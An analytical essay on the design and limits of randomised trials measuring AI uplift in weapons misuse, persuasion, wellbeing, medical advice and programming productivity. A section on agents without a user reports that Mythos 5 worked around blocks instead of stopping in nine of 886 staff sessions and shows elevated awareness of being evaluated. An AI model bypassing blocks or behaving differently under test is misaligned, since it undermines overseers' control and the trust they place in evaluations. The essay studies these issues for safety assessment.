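The paper's finding about safeguards deserves even more caution. The paper reports that 89.6% of AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and concludes that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The figure comes from a language model's coding of participants' written comments, so it counts people who did not mention a difficulty. The same coding recorded refusals by language models for 22% of participants in the control condition, who had no language model.

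### Amazon's planning trial

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, wanted a rule for deciding before release whether a model helps attackers too much. Their threshold exceedance criteria specify who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack the exercise has to cover, and how much the model must improve people's plans to exceed the threshold. For most domains, they define a non-expert as someone who has taken at least one relevant college course but has not finished a degree in the field. They reason that experts would not need a model's advice and that people with no training could not act on it. The second claim is an assumption that an uplift trial could test.

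The team invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants, each of whom wrote a plan for a fictional attacker with a fixed goal and budget. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Participants fell into three groups:

- The control group planned for a day with internet search and no model.
- The treatment group planned for a day with an unreleased model.
- The crossover group planned for a day without the model, then came back for a second day to revise the plan with it.

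This design separates two kinds of uplift. "Generative" uplift is the improvement when people use the model from the start. The team measured it by comparing the treatment group's plans with everyone's first-day plans made without the model. "Revisionist" uplift is the improvement when people use the model to rework an existing plan. The team measured it by comparing the two versions of the crossover group's plans.

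At least two technical and two operational specialists scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. They rated accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated the chances of success as percentages. Uplift, whether generative or revisionist, counted as material if the difference on any one metric was both statistically significant after correction for the number of metrics and at least 10% of the scale.

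| Domain | Crossover / control / treatment | Material uplift | Rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 / 47 / 45 | No | 69% | 11% (55%) |
| Biological | 45 / 45 / 49 | No | 19% | 7% (26%) |
| Radiological | 43 / 42 / 35 | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) |
| Nuclear | 45 / 44 / 46 | No | 26% | 8% (17%) |

(The groups add up to 531 rather than 527, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

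Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The column for expert-level ratings shows why a control group matters. Specialists rated the model's instructions as expert-level about as often in the chemical domain as in the radiological one, but access to the model improved chemical plans too little to count as material uplift.

The last column is less informative. Each threshold is based on the share of known historical plots in which a weapon was used or, for nuclear material, on how often thieves kept what they stole. The radiological threshold is based on only 3 plots out of 42. The radiological plans, at 23%, would have failed the biological threshold. The estimates also cover only plans written with the model, so they don't measure uplift.

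Gupta and colleagues call the trial randomised, but they describe no random procedure, only an attempt to balance the groups on previous experience with language models. The trial also had nobody revise a plan without the model. The crossover group had four more hours to work on the second day, so some of its improvement may have come from the extra time. This could make revisionist uplift look larger than it was, though a domain still had to show generative uplift to pass.

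Before releasing the model, Amazon responded to the result by adding training examples aimed at the radiological weaknesses and updating its content filter. It then retested the model under the same criteria and found that it no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is the clearest published case of an uplift trial changing a model. However, the paper gives no sample size or scores for the retest, so readers cannot tell whether the effect disappeared or the second test was too small to detect it.

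### Persuasion

Trials of persuasion can be much larger, because an online conversation costs little and can change an opinion within minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four pre-registered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

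| Human persuaders | Shift by humans, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them used a tool for two four-hour sessions that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which was not significant.

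The most useful experiment for explaining the result limited how fast the AI replied and how much it wrote. Normally it replied within a second and averaged 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a similar speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The volume of information therefore seems to explain most of the advantage, although the experiment cannot show how much length and speed each contributed because it changed both together.

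The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The team had not pre-registered this follow-up.

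### Wellbeing and medical advice

A trial of chatbots and wellbeing shows that a study can randomise people and still leave its most quoted finding uncertain. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three formats (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

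People who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study, even after adjusting for differences at the start. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more. On average, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that something else, such as the season, could explain the fall, because the study had no group without a chatbot.

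The random assignment allows fairer comparisons between the kinds of chatbot, and the voice versions looked slightly better than text. But this analysis adjusted for daily use, which was itself affected by the type of chatbot. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Comparing only people with equal use therefore undoes some of the balance that randomisation created, because someone who spends ten minutes a day with a text chatbot may differ from someone who spends ten minutes a day with an engaging voice.

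*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a medical trial by researchers at Oxford that is closer to the uplift studies. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it. Some used one of three language models, and the control group used any source they liked. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

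The table sets the trials side by side.

| Trial | People | Comparison | Assignment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 cells | Language model and internet, or internet alone | Random | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | GPT-4 and web, or web alone | Random | At most mild uplift, not significant after correction |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 | Three arms | Described only as controlled | No significant uplift |
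| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 per condition | With or without Claude | Described only as controlled | 2.53 times with Opus 4 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Models and internet, or internet alone | Random | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | 57 | With or without models | Random for 47, alternating for 10 | Accuracy from about 5% to 17% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Unreleased model or internet search | Balanced on AI experience, no random method described | Material uplift in one domain of four |
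| Hackenburg and colleagues | 6,923 | AI or human persuaders | Random | AI ahead of every human group |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Kinds of chatbot and conversation | Random | Heavier users fared worse (a correlation) |
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 | Language model or any other source | Random | No better than control |

### Explaining the disagreement

The sharpest conflict is between the wet-lab trial, which found no clear benefit, and *LLM Novice Uplift*, which found a large one. Both studied biology novices in 2025 with largely the same models, so the age of the models cannot explain the difference. It may explain why the RAND and OpenAI trials found so little benefit, since they used models from about two years earlier.

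Hong and colleagues' results fit poorly with the obvious explanation that AI helps with written work and not with physical work. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes steady hands and sterile technique. It gave no advantage in assembling DNA, which depends more on the desk work of choosing the right fragments and materials. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner, but they ordered the correct ones at about the same rate as participants without it. Hong and colleagues still suggest a version of the explanation, which is that much laboratory skill is easier to show than to describe. That would fit the high ratings that both arms gave YouTube.

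The written trials also disagree with one another. Participants in Amazon's trial only wrote plans, yet the model gave them no material uplift in biology. The physical skill required probably explains some of the low success in the wet lab, but it is not a general explanation for why trials differ.

Another possibility is that models can answer the questions correctly, but novices using them don't end up with the right answers. The Oxford trial is the strongest evidence for this, because the same models did well alone and badly when people used them. *LLM Novice Uplift* found a similar gap on some question sets. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices using them, and on LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, they scored 61% against 42%. The participants had the questions in front of them and could have passed them to a model, so some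 of the loss must have come after the model answered, when people chose between conflicting answers or rejected a correct one. About half of the participants expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed.

A laboratory makes this harder, because the novice has no written question to paste in. If her cells are dying, she has to notice that something is wrong and decide which details matter before she can ask for help. Experts have already done this for the model when they write benchmark questions. If this explanation is right, the gap between benchmark scores and human performance should grow as tasks become less like exam questions, and the comparison between *LLM Novice Uplift* and the wet-lab trial fits that pattern. The persuasion trials fit too, since no novice had to operate the AI. It was used to talk directly to the people being persuaded, under instructions that researchers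 had already found effective.

Still, poor questioning cannot fully explain the results. The wet lab transcripts contain many wrong answers, particularly about DNA sequences, and asking a better question does not always correct them. *LLM Novice Uplift* also includes cases where people with AI did better than the model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%.

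Differences between control groups explain more of the disagreement between trials than is clear from the headlines. In the first persuasion experiment, the AI moved opinions by about 12.9 points more than a non-political chat did. It beat members of the public by 8.2 points and elite debaters by 4.6. The AI performed the same in each comparison, but the reported effect shrank by almost two-thirds as the alternative improved. In the virology task in *LLM Novice Uplift*, giving everyone the key paper may likewise have removed the AI's benefit. However, this is a single task, and some models refused to help with it, which could also have removed the benefit.

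In the wet lab, the internet worked well for some tasks, and more than half of the control arm learned to grow cells without AI. On the questions in *LLM Novice Uplift*, people searching the internet were right only about 5% of the time. AI could multiply a score of 5% by far more than a score of 55%, which cannot even double without exceeding 100%.

This also makes the choice of scale important. The table takes one result from each study and expresses it in three ways.

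| Result | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio of rates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering biology questions | 5% | 17% | 12 points | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points | 1.25 | 1.8 |

(The odds ratio for the questions is 3.9 rather than 4.16 because the accuracies are rounded.) In percentage points, the wet-lab result is slightly larger than the one that *LLM Novice Uplift* describes as fourfold. Both scales are valid, since the difference shows how many more people out of a thousand would succeed and the ratio shows how far AI multiplies a rare ability. But comparing a ratio from one trial with a difference from another is misleading.

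Results also depend on the scoring rule. The wet-lab trial's main outcome required success at three hard tasks, while *LLM Novice Uplift* scored each question separately. Any single metric could trigger Amazon's rule, but only if that metric improved both when people started from scratch and when they revised. In at least one domain, the two effects were significant and had opposite signs. Under this rule, a model that greatly helped people start but did nothing for those who already had a plan would pass as safe.

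Low power explains some of the null results. A trial with 15 cells could have detected only a very large effect. The wet-lab trial's interval for the main outcome ends at 2.62, and the interval in *LLM Novice Uplift* starts at 2.63. One is a ratio of rates and the other a ratio of odds, and on the same scale they would overlap slightly. The true relative effect could therefore be the same in both studies, at a little under three, but only if chance made the wet-lab estimate too low and the *LLM Novice Uplift* estimate too high.

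Amazon's trial is large, but its power within a domain is modest. Suppose that 45 people use the model from the start, 90 do not, and scores have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the difference between the averages is then

$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{45}+\frac{1}{90}} \approx 0.18\,\sigma$$

The chemical and biological plans had about 29 metrics each: five for each of five stages, plus four for the whole plan. Amazon corrected for this with the Bonferroni method, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. If it divided by 29, a difference would have to exceed about 3.1 standard errors to be significant. The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about four standard errors, or 0.7σ. If σ were a fifth of the scale, that would be about 15% of the scale, and Amazon regards 10% as material. So the trial could easily have missed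 material uplift in biology. But low power does not explain why only radiology passed, because radiology had the fewest participants.

The evidence best supports a combination of these explanations, as none is sufficient alone. Novices fail to get much of what models know when the task is not already posed as a question, and differences in control arms and scales make the remaining disagreement look larger than it is. A trial could test this by giving the same novices a laboratory problem in two forms, as an expert's written question and as a failed experiment on the bench, with and without AI for each.

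### Whether trials understate or overstate real effects

People who worry about misuse usually argue that trials understate what AI can do. A determined attacker would not face the wet lab's time limits and could practise with the models for a year. The ten people who answered most of the questions in *LLM Novice Uplift* were paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. A model can also become more useful after its release, as other people build tools around it. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems specialised for biology that make fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the tasks that ordinary chatbots did badly in their trial. Even a larger sample will miss the few users who matter most if they never volunteer.

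There are equally good reasons to think that trials overstate the effect. The wet-lab trial switched off safety classifiers that ordinary users encounter, and its ban on messaging kept the control arm from asking a knowledgeable friend. If AI mostly replaces help that people could have found elsewhere, the trial credits it with too much. (A lone attacker who cannot risk asking anyone is a different case, and for him the rule is realistic.)

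Planning exercises may also overstate effects because their scores depend on specialists' judgement. Amazon removed remarks that revealed the use of a model, but style may reveal it too. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, answers written with AI were longer and contained more numbered steps. If specialists give higher marks to plans that look thorough, or to plans they guess a model helped write, part of the measured uplift is an improvement in presentation. Amazon also told its specialists to judge each stage as if all earlier stages had succeeded. This does not by itself bias the comparison, because it applied to every group, but a high score for one stage does not indicate whether the whole plan would work.

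The stocked laboratory made success easier, so the trial overstates the success rate, but it may overstate or understate the gap between the arms. If AI would have been especially useful for finding suppliers or setting up a laboratory, a trial that skips those stages misses some of its benefit. If nobody could manage those stages with or without AI, the trial reports a gap that would be zero in practice. The wet-lab data can't show which is true, because no participant attempted those stages.

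In persuasion trials, researchers can check whether an effect lasts by measuring opinions again later. Opinions measured straight after a conversation overstated its lasting effect by a factor of nearly seven. Participants were also paid to give the conversation their attention, typically for 14 minutes, and few voters would listen to a stranger's political argument for that long. But many people now talk to chatbots every day, and the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

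## Safety claims that are hard or impossible to randomise

Every trial described so far had willing participants, a task that was safe to attempt and an outcome common enough to count. Many claims about AI safety lack at least one of these, because they concern people who would never enrol, outcomes that nobody is allowed to cause, events too rare to appear in a sample, or AI systems that act without a user. Researchers can partly work around these problems, mostly by testing a related claim that is easier to test.

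### Stand-ins for attackers

Researchers can't recruit terrorists to find out whether AI helps them. They use students, professionals or subject experts instead, and Paskov and colleagues point out that these people have different motives, incentives and constraints. This can bias a result in either direction. A student paid by the hour has less reason to persist than someone committed to a cause, but she can also work openly. Some participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* counted as novices based on their self-reported backgrounds but already had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, so they may have got more out of AI than a typical beginner would.

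Cost causes a milder version of the problem, because a larger budget can fix it, whereas researchers could not recruit a sample of attackers at any budget. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. With more money, the researcher could have recruited lawyers, or at least run a small trial with them to check whether students are a fair substitute.

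Researchers can narrow the gap between stand-ins and real attackers by paying participants for success rather than attendance, and by recruiting people from several backgrounds. If AI helps students, technicians and engineers about equally, it's easier to believe that it would help an attacker with similar skills. Comparing these groups deals with differences in ability but not in motive.

Another proposal is to use phased releases, in which a company gives a new model to some users before others. If the order depends on something like server capacity rather than on who the users are, comparing early and late users comes close to a randomised trial. The comparison also involves real users. But few of them would be attackers, and the company would rarely learn what those attackers did after the chat, so the method is better suited to questions about ordinary users.

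### Teams of experts

People with scientific training were behind some of the best-known chemical and biological attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior biodefence researcher. In his post for METR, Righetti expects trials of expert teams to be substantially harder to run than trials of novices, because experts are harder to recruit, success at novel research is harder to define, and research that could be used for harm needs closer oversight.

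An exercise Anthropic ran in June 2026 illustrates all three difficulties. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in language models, using the company's new model, Claude Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. To keep the work safe, the task was defensive. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered plant disease. Two of the generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

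The exercise can't show that, because every team had the model. If expertise in plant disease was never much use for this task, the result would have looked the same. With only six teams, the result could also be due to chance. If all six were equally good, generalists would take the top two places in about one exercise out of five (3/6 × 2/5).

Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and five biologists. This time the specialists did slightly better, though the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from which kind of team. The newer model may have helped generalists less, or the second group of specialists may have been better, but chance is enough to explain the change. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, though none of them had tried it without the model.

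A proper test would need four groups, with specialists and generalists each working with and without AI. Write *G* for the generalists' average score and *S* for the specialists'. The quantity of interest is how much more AI helps generalists than specialists:

$$\Delta = (G_{\text{AI}} - G_{\text{none}}) - (S_{\text{AI}} - S_{\text{none}})$$

This combines four averages, so its standard error is large. With *n* teams in each group and scores that have a standard deviation of σ, it is

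$$SE = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For 80% power in an ordinary two-sided test, the true Δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Even if AI closed the gap by a full standard deviation, which is a large effect, the trial would need 32 teams per group. That would require 64 specialists in one narrow field, and Anthropic had three in June and two in September.

Someone would also have to score plans that have never been carried out, and experts can disagree about the scores. In Anthropic's September tests, two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4.

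Some research tasks have answers that a grader can check. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has asked 57 people to predict how RNA sequences behave, and it scores their predictions against laboratory measurements they have not seen. Anthropic gives its models the same task. However, the problem has already been chosen and the data supplied, so a task like this barely tests open-ended ideas or strategic judgement. Weaknesses in those two areas were Anthropic's main reasons for judging that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now, which seems right given how much of the method has yet to be worked out.

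### One route at a time

Researchers running a trial have to pick one route to harm and define a task that represents it, whereas an attacker can pick whichever route AI makes easiest. A single well-run trial can therefore show that AI helps with the route it tests, but cannot rule out that AI helps with others.

In the METR post, Righetti says he still finds the wet-lab trial informative about many other threat models, especially because AI models' benchmark scores appear highly correlated across fields. Amazon's planning trial found material uplift in only one of four domains, which is a reason for caution about generalising this way, although the trial could have missed effects in the other three.

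Even the chosen route may not be realistic. A researcher working on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that one of the team's biggest worries was whether its artificial computer networks were realistic enough. If they weren't, the measured uplift would matter little.

Several interviewees favoured a shared library of standard tasks contributed by many organisations. Before a trial began, its designers would also ask experts and policymakers how well each task represents the real-world activity and what they would conclude from each possible result, and record the answers. That would stop people from dismissing an unwelcome result afterwards by calling the task irrelevant. However, a library can include only the routes that somebody has thought of, and a complete public list of promising routes would itself be dangerous.

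### Proxy outcomes

No ethics board would allow a misuse trial to produce the outcome of concern, so trials measure a proxy, such as work with harmless materials, answers to questions, or a written plan.

The ethical worry in a misuse trial is what participants given AI might learn to do. The usual objection to trials is the opposite, that the control group misses out on something good. In *Unleashing the policy potential of rigorous impact evaluation and randomised trials*, Jacobzone, Bowers and colleagues (2025), who work for the OECD and the Australian government, discuss that objection and suggest waiting lists, so that everyone gets the benefit eventually. In a misuse trial, a waiting list only postpones the risk.

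A proxy can also give the wrong size of effect even if it measures a necessary step. Suppose that 10 people in 100 complete the proxy task unaided and 20 in 100 complete it with AI, a risk ratio of 2. Suppose also that 20% of the 10 who need no help could go on to finish the real task, or two people. If the extra 10 who complete the proxy only with AI are less able, and only 2% of them could finish, they add 0.2 of a person on average. The real ratio is then 2.2 / 2, or 1.1. If AI also helped with the later stages, the real ratio could be well above 2, but the proxy trial would still find a ratio of 2.

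Participants' own impressions are a particularly weak proxy. In June Anthropic had five teams of non-experts plan catastrophic biological scenarios with Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. Automated scores can mislead too. Anthropic increasingly doubts that a good score on one DNA design benchmark means the designs would work biologically, so it intends to drop the benchmark. The scoring may reject some valid designs and pass others that would fail.

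Forecasting is one way to connect a proxy to the real outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results of the wet-lab trial. It then looked at how the actual results changed their views of biological risk. This makes the inference from laboratory tasks to real attacks explicit, so others can criticise it, but the inference is still a judgement, and nobody has measured how good it is.

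Publishing a trial's results may also help an attacker. Before Hong and colleagues published the wet-lab trial, a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks and authorised publication. Many studies give much less detail than that trial. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Another suggested giving vetted readers the full methods and everyone else a summary. Governments could then check the work, but independent researchers without clearance would have to trust the governments' assessment.

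### Rare events

If nobody in a trial manages to do something dangerous, the true success rate may still be well above zero. When each person has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that none of *n* people succeeds is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with seeing no successes, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

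If none of the 150 people in a trial succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 3/150, or 2%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were 1%, a trial of that size would have no successes 22% of the time.

Even these figures are too optimistic for a trial with two arms, because only half of the 150 people would have AI. If none of them succeeded, the success rate with AI could still be as high as 4%. The rule also assumes that the participants are a random sample of the people of interest, in this case attackers, and student volunteers are not.

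A rate of 2% would be alarming if thousands of people were likely to try. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 people with AI and not a single success among them. Comparing two rare rates is harder still. Suppose that AI doubles the chance of success from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The sample-size formula used for the wet-lab trial then gives

$$n = \frac{8.57 \times (0.0001 + 0.0002)}{0.0001^2} \approx 257{,}000$$

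people per arm.

The main remedy is to break the rare event into more common stages, measure the success rate at each and multiply the rates. If each rate is measured among all participants, multiplying them assumes that success at one stage is unrelated to success at another. That assumption can be badly wrong, as in the wet-lab trial. In the control arm, 18% of people assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus, which they could attempt only after growing the cells. Multiplying the two rates predicts that 2.2% would complete all three core tasks, but 6.6% did, three times as many, presumably because the same able people tended to succeed at both. That comparison rests on only five people who completed all three, but the error could be much larger with a longer chain of stages. Researchers can instead measure success at each stage among those who passed the one before, but very few people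 reach the last stages.

### AI systems without a user

A trial of AI access can't test a claim about what an AI agent does on its own, such as whether it will bypass a restriction, because there is no person to assign to an arm. Researchers can instead compare runs of the agent under different conditions.

Comparing conditions is easier with a fixed model than with people in one respect. A researcher can restart the model with no memory of its last attempt and change one condition, whereas a person can attempt a task for the first time only once. Random assignment therefore matters less, though randomising the order of the runs still guards against bias from changes in servers or software during the test.

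In June Anthropic had its models predict which altered virus shells, of a kind used in gene therapy, would assemble correctly. It ran each model eight times in each of five conditions, which differed in the tools and training data available. Several earlier models did worse when given potentially misleading data, while Mythos 5's performance stayed stable. This is useful evidence about how the models handle bad data, but it doesn't show whether a biologist would predict better with Mythos 5 than without it. The eight runs are also more like eight measurements of one person than measurements of eight people, so extra runs would provide more information about that model but little about the next one.

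The rule of three is less of an obstacle when testing a model, because 30,000 runs are far easier to arrange than 30,000 volunteers. The resulting limit applies only to situations like those in the test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 shows elevated awareness of being evaluated, so its behaviour in tests may differ from its behaviour in real use.

Records of real use avoid some of this difficulty. Anthropic used Claude to look for problems in 886 everyday uses of a nearly final Mythos 5 by its own staff, and listed nine cases in which the model worked around a block instead of stopping. That gives a rough rate of about 1%, but there is no comparison group. A company could add an extra permission check to a random half of its sessions and see whether such cases were less common in that half. This would test the check under real conditions, but at that rate it would need thousands of sessions,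 and it could easily miss a much rarer and more serious failure.

### Rules for a few companies and measures for many people

Laws on advanced AI often bind only a handful of developers. Suppose a law would apply to six companies, and a government could somehow impose it on three of them chosen at random. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six. Even if all three regulated companies had better safety records than the other three, the one-sided P value would be 1/20, so no outcome of this trial could fall below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The companies also copy and compete with one another, so the law would affect those it did not bind.

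Jacobzone and colleagues describe methods for evaluating measures that governments can't randomise. One is to compare changes over time in a place that adopts a rule with those in a similar place that doesn't. This would work badly for the AI safety laws in New York and California, because a developer that changes its model to comply will probably sell the same model in every other state.

Another method compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. In Washington state, drivers face penalties if their blood alcohol level is above 0.08. Drivers just above the limit are much like those just below it, but those just above it were substantially less likely to drink and drive again, which suggests that the penalties work. This method needs many cases near the cut-off. If an AI law applied above a certain amount of computing power, few developers, if any, would be close enough to the cut-off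 to compare.

Measures aimed at users or staff are much better suited to trials, because there are thousands of people to randomise. A company could show a warning to half of its users, or an employer could draw lots to decide which offices receive training first. In the second design, every office eventually gets the training, but the comparison ends once they all have, so the trial can't measure long-term effects. Legal rules on equal treatment can also obstruct such trials. France had to amend its constitution in 2003 to allow experiments in public services.

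The closest real example is the Education Endowment Foundation's trial of ChatGPT with a written guide for teachers, but its main outcome was workload, not safety. No similar trial of a safeguard against weapons-related misuse seems to have been published. Attackers would be so rare among the users in such a trial that both arms might record none. The trial could much more easily measure how often the safeguard blocks legitimate scientists, so a developer might have precise evidence about that but almost none about how much misuse the safeguard prevents.

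## How the comparison fails while a trial is running

A trial with a good question and enough participants can still go wrong after it starts. The difference between the two arms' averages gives the effect of AI only under three assumptions. Everyone in the AI arm must have the same model and tools throughout. AI must not reach the control arm, whether through people who break the rules or through tips from friends in the AI arm. And people must not join, hold back work or drop out because of what AI would do for them.

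Medical researchers face all three problems too, but the problems are worse in AI trials. AI companies update chatbots without notice, while a drug company doesn't reformulate its pill halfway through a trial. Anyone in the control arm who has a phone can also open a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial's control arm usually can't get the pill elsewhere.

The third assumption failed most visibly in two trials by METR. METR measures how much AI speeds up programmers because faster programming could speed up AI development.

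### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. METR paid sixteen developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that they had already worked on for five years on average.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took two hours on average.

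Randomising tasks rather than people puts every developer in both arms. Defining the tasks before randomising them also matters. Some earlier studies instead measured output by counting lines of code or changes submitted, and AI can raise both counts by making code wordier or splitting one job into several.

The analysis used the forecasts to allow for some tasks being harder than others:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

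Here *T*<sub>i</sub> is the time task *i* took, AI<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and *T̂*<sub>i</sub> is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The ratio of time with AI to time without it, *e*<sup>β</sup>, was 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but by chance the tasks with AI were slightly harder, and adjusting for the forecasts corrects for that.

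The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The assumptions held fairly well. Reviewers watched 54 recordings of tasks without AI and found AI use in three, about 6%, at least one of them apparently accidental. Contamination at that rate would make a true slowdown of 20% look like 19%. The team also excluded one developer for widespread cheating. Developers reported their own times, which could have biased the results in AI's favour, but on the tasks where the team could check, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the reports.

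On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and in 16% of the labelled recordings of these tasks they never prompted a model. The trial therefore estimated the effect of allowing AI, which is what an employer controls, rather than the effect of using it on every task.

After the trial, a developer told the team that he or she would probably not take part again, because it required doing half the work without AI. This suggested that later trials could run into trouble.

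### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with nearly the same design. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. Pay fell to $50 an hour. By then, many developers had started using agents, programs such as Claude Code that carry out multi-step jobs by themselves.

| Group | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
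|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the follow-up's estimates is statistically significant. Judging by the widths of the intervals, the change from +19% to −18% is a little over two standard errors, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But six of the original 16 developers are missing from the −18% estimate, and the tasks were different.

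In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data gave an unreliable signal. The main reason was that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason, according to METR (2026). One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

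Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 10 minutes on six of them and 60 minutes on the other four, so it saves 300 minutes out of 1,000, or 30%. If the developer withholds the four tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%. The coin flip still works for the remaining six tasks, so 10% is correct for them, but it understates the saving across all ten.

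Losing tasks after the coin flip is worse, because it biases the comparison even for the tasks that developers submitted. Suppose AI makes no difference to how long tasks take, and that half the tasks take one hour and half take four. Developers finish everything when they have AI, but abandon half of the four-hour tasks when they don't. The average finished task takes 2.5 hours with AI and 2 hours without it, so AI appears to make tasks take 25% longer. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish tasks that the coin flip had assigned to them without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had asked developers in the first trial to commit to every assigned task, and only 13 tasks went unfinished for lack of time, split almost evenly between the arms. That commitment is harder to keep when developers strongly dislike working without AI.

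METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit of AI. That depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most, and the developers in the first trial had been wrong even about whether it helped. An outside reanalysis gives METR's view some support. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6% saving over the whole sample. On tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, the saving was 12%, compared with 5% on the rest. (The one-hour cut-off partly picks out long tasks, since nobody can save an hour on a 50-minute job.)

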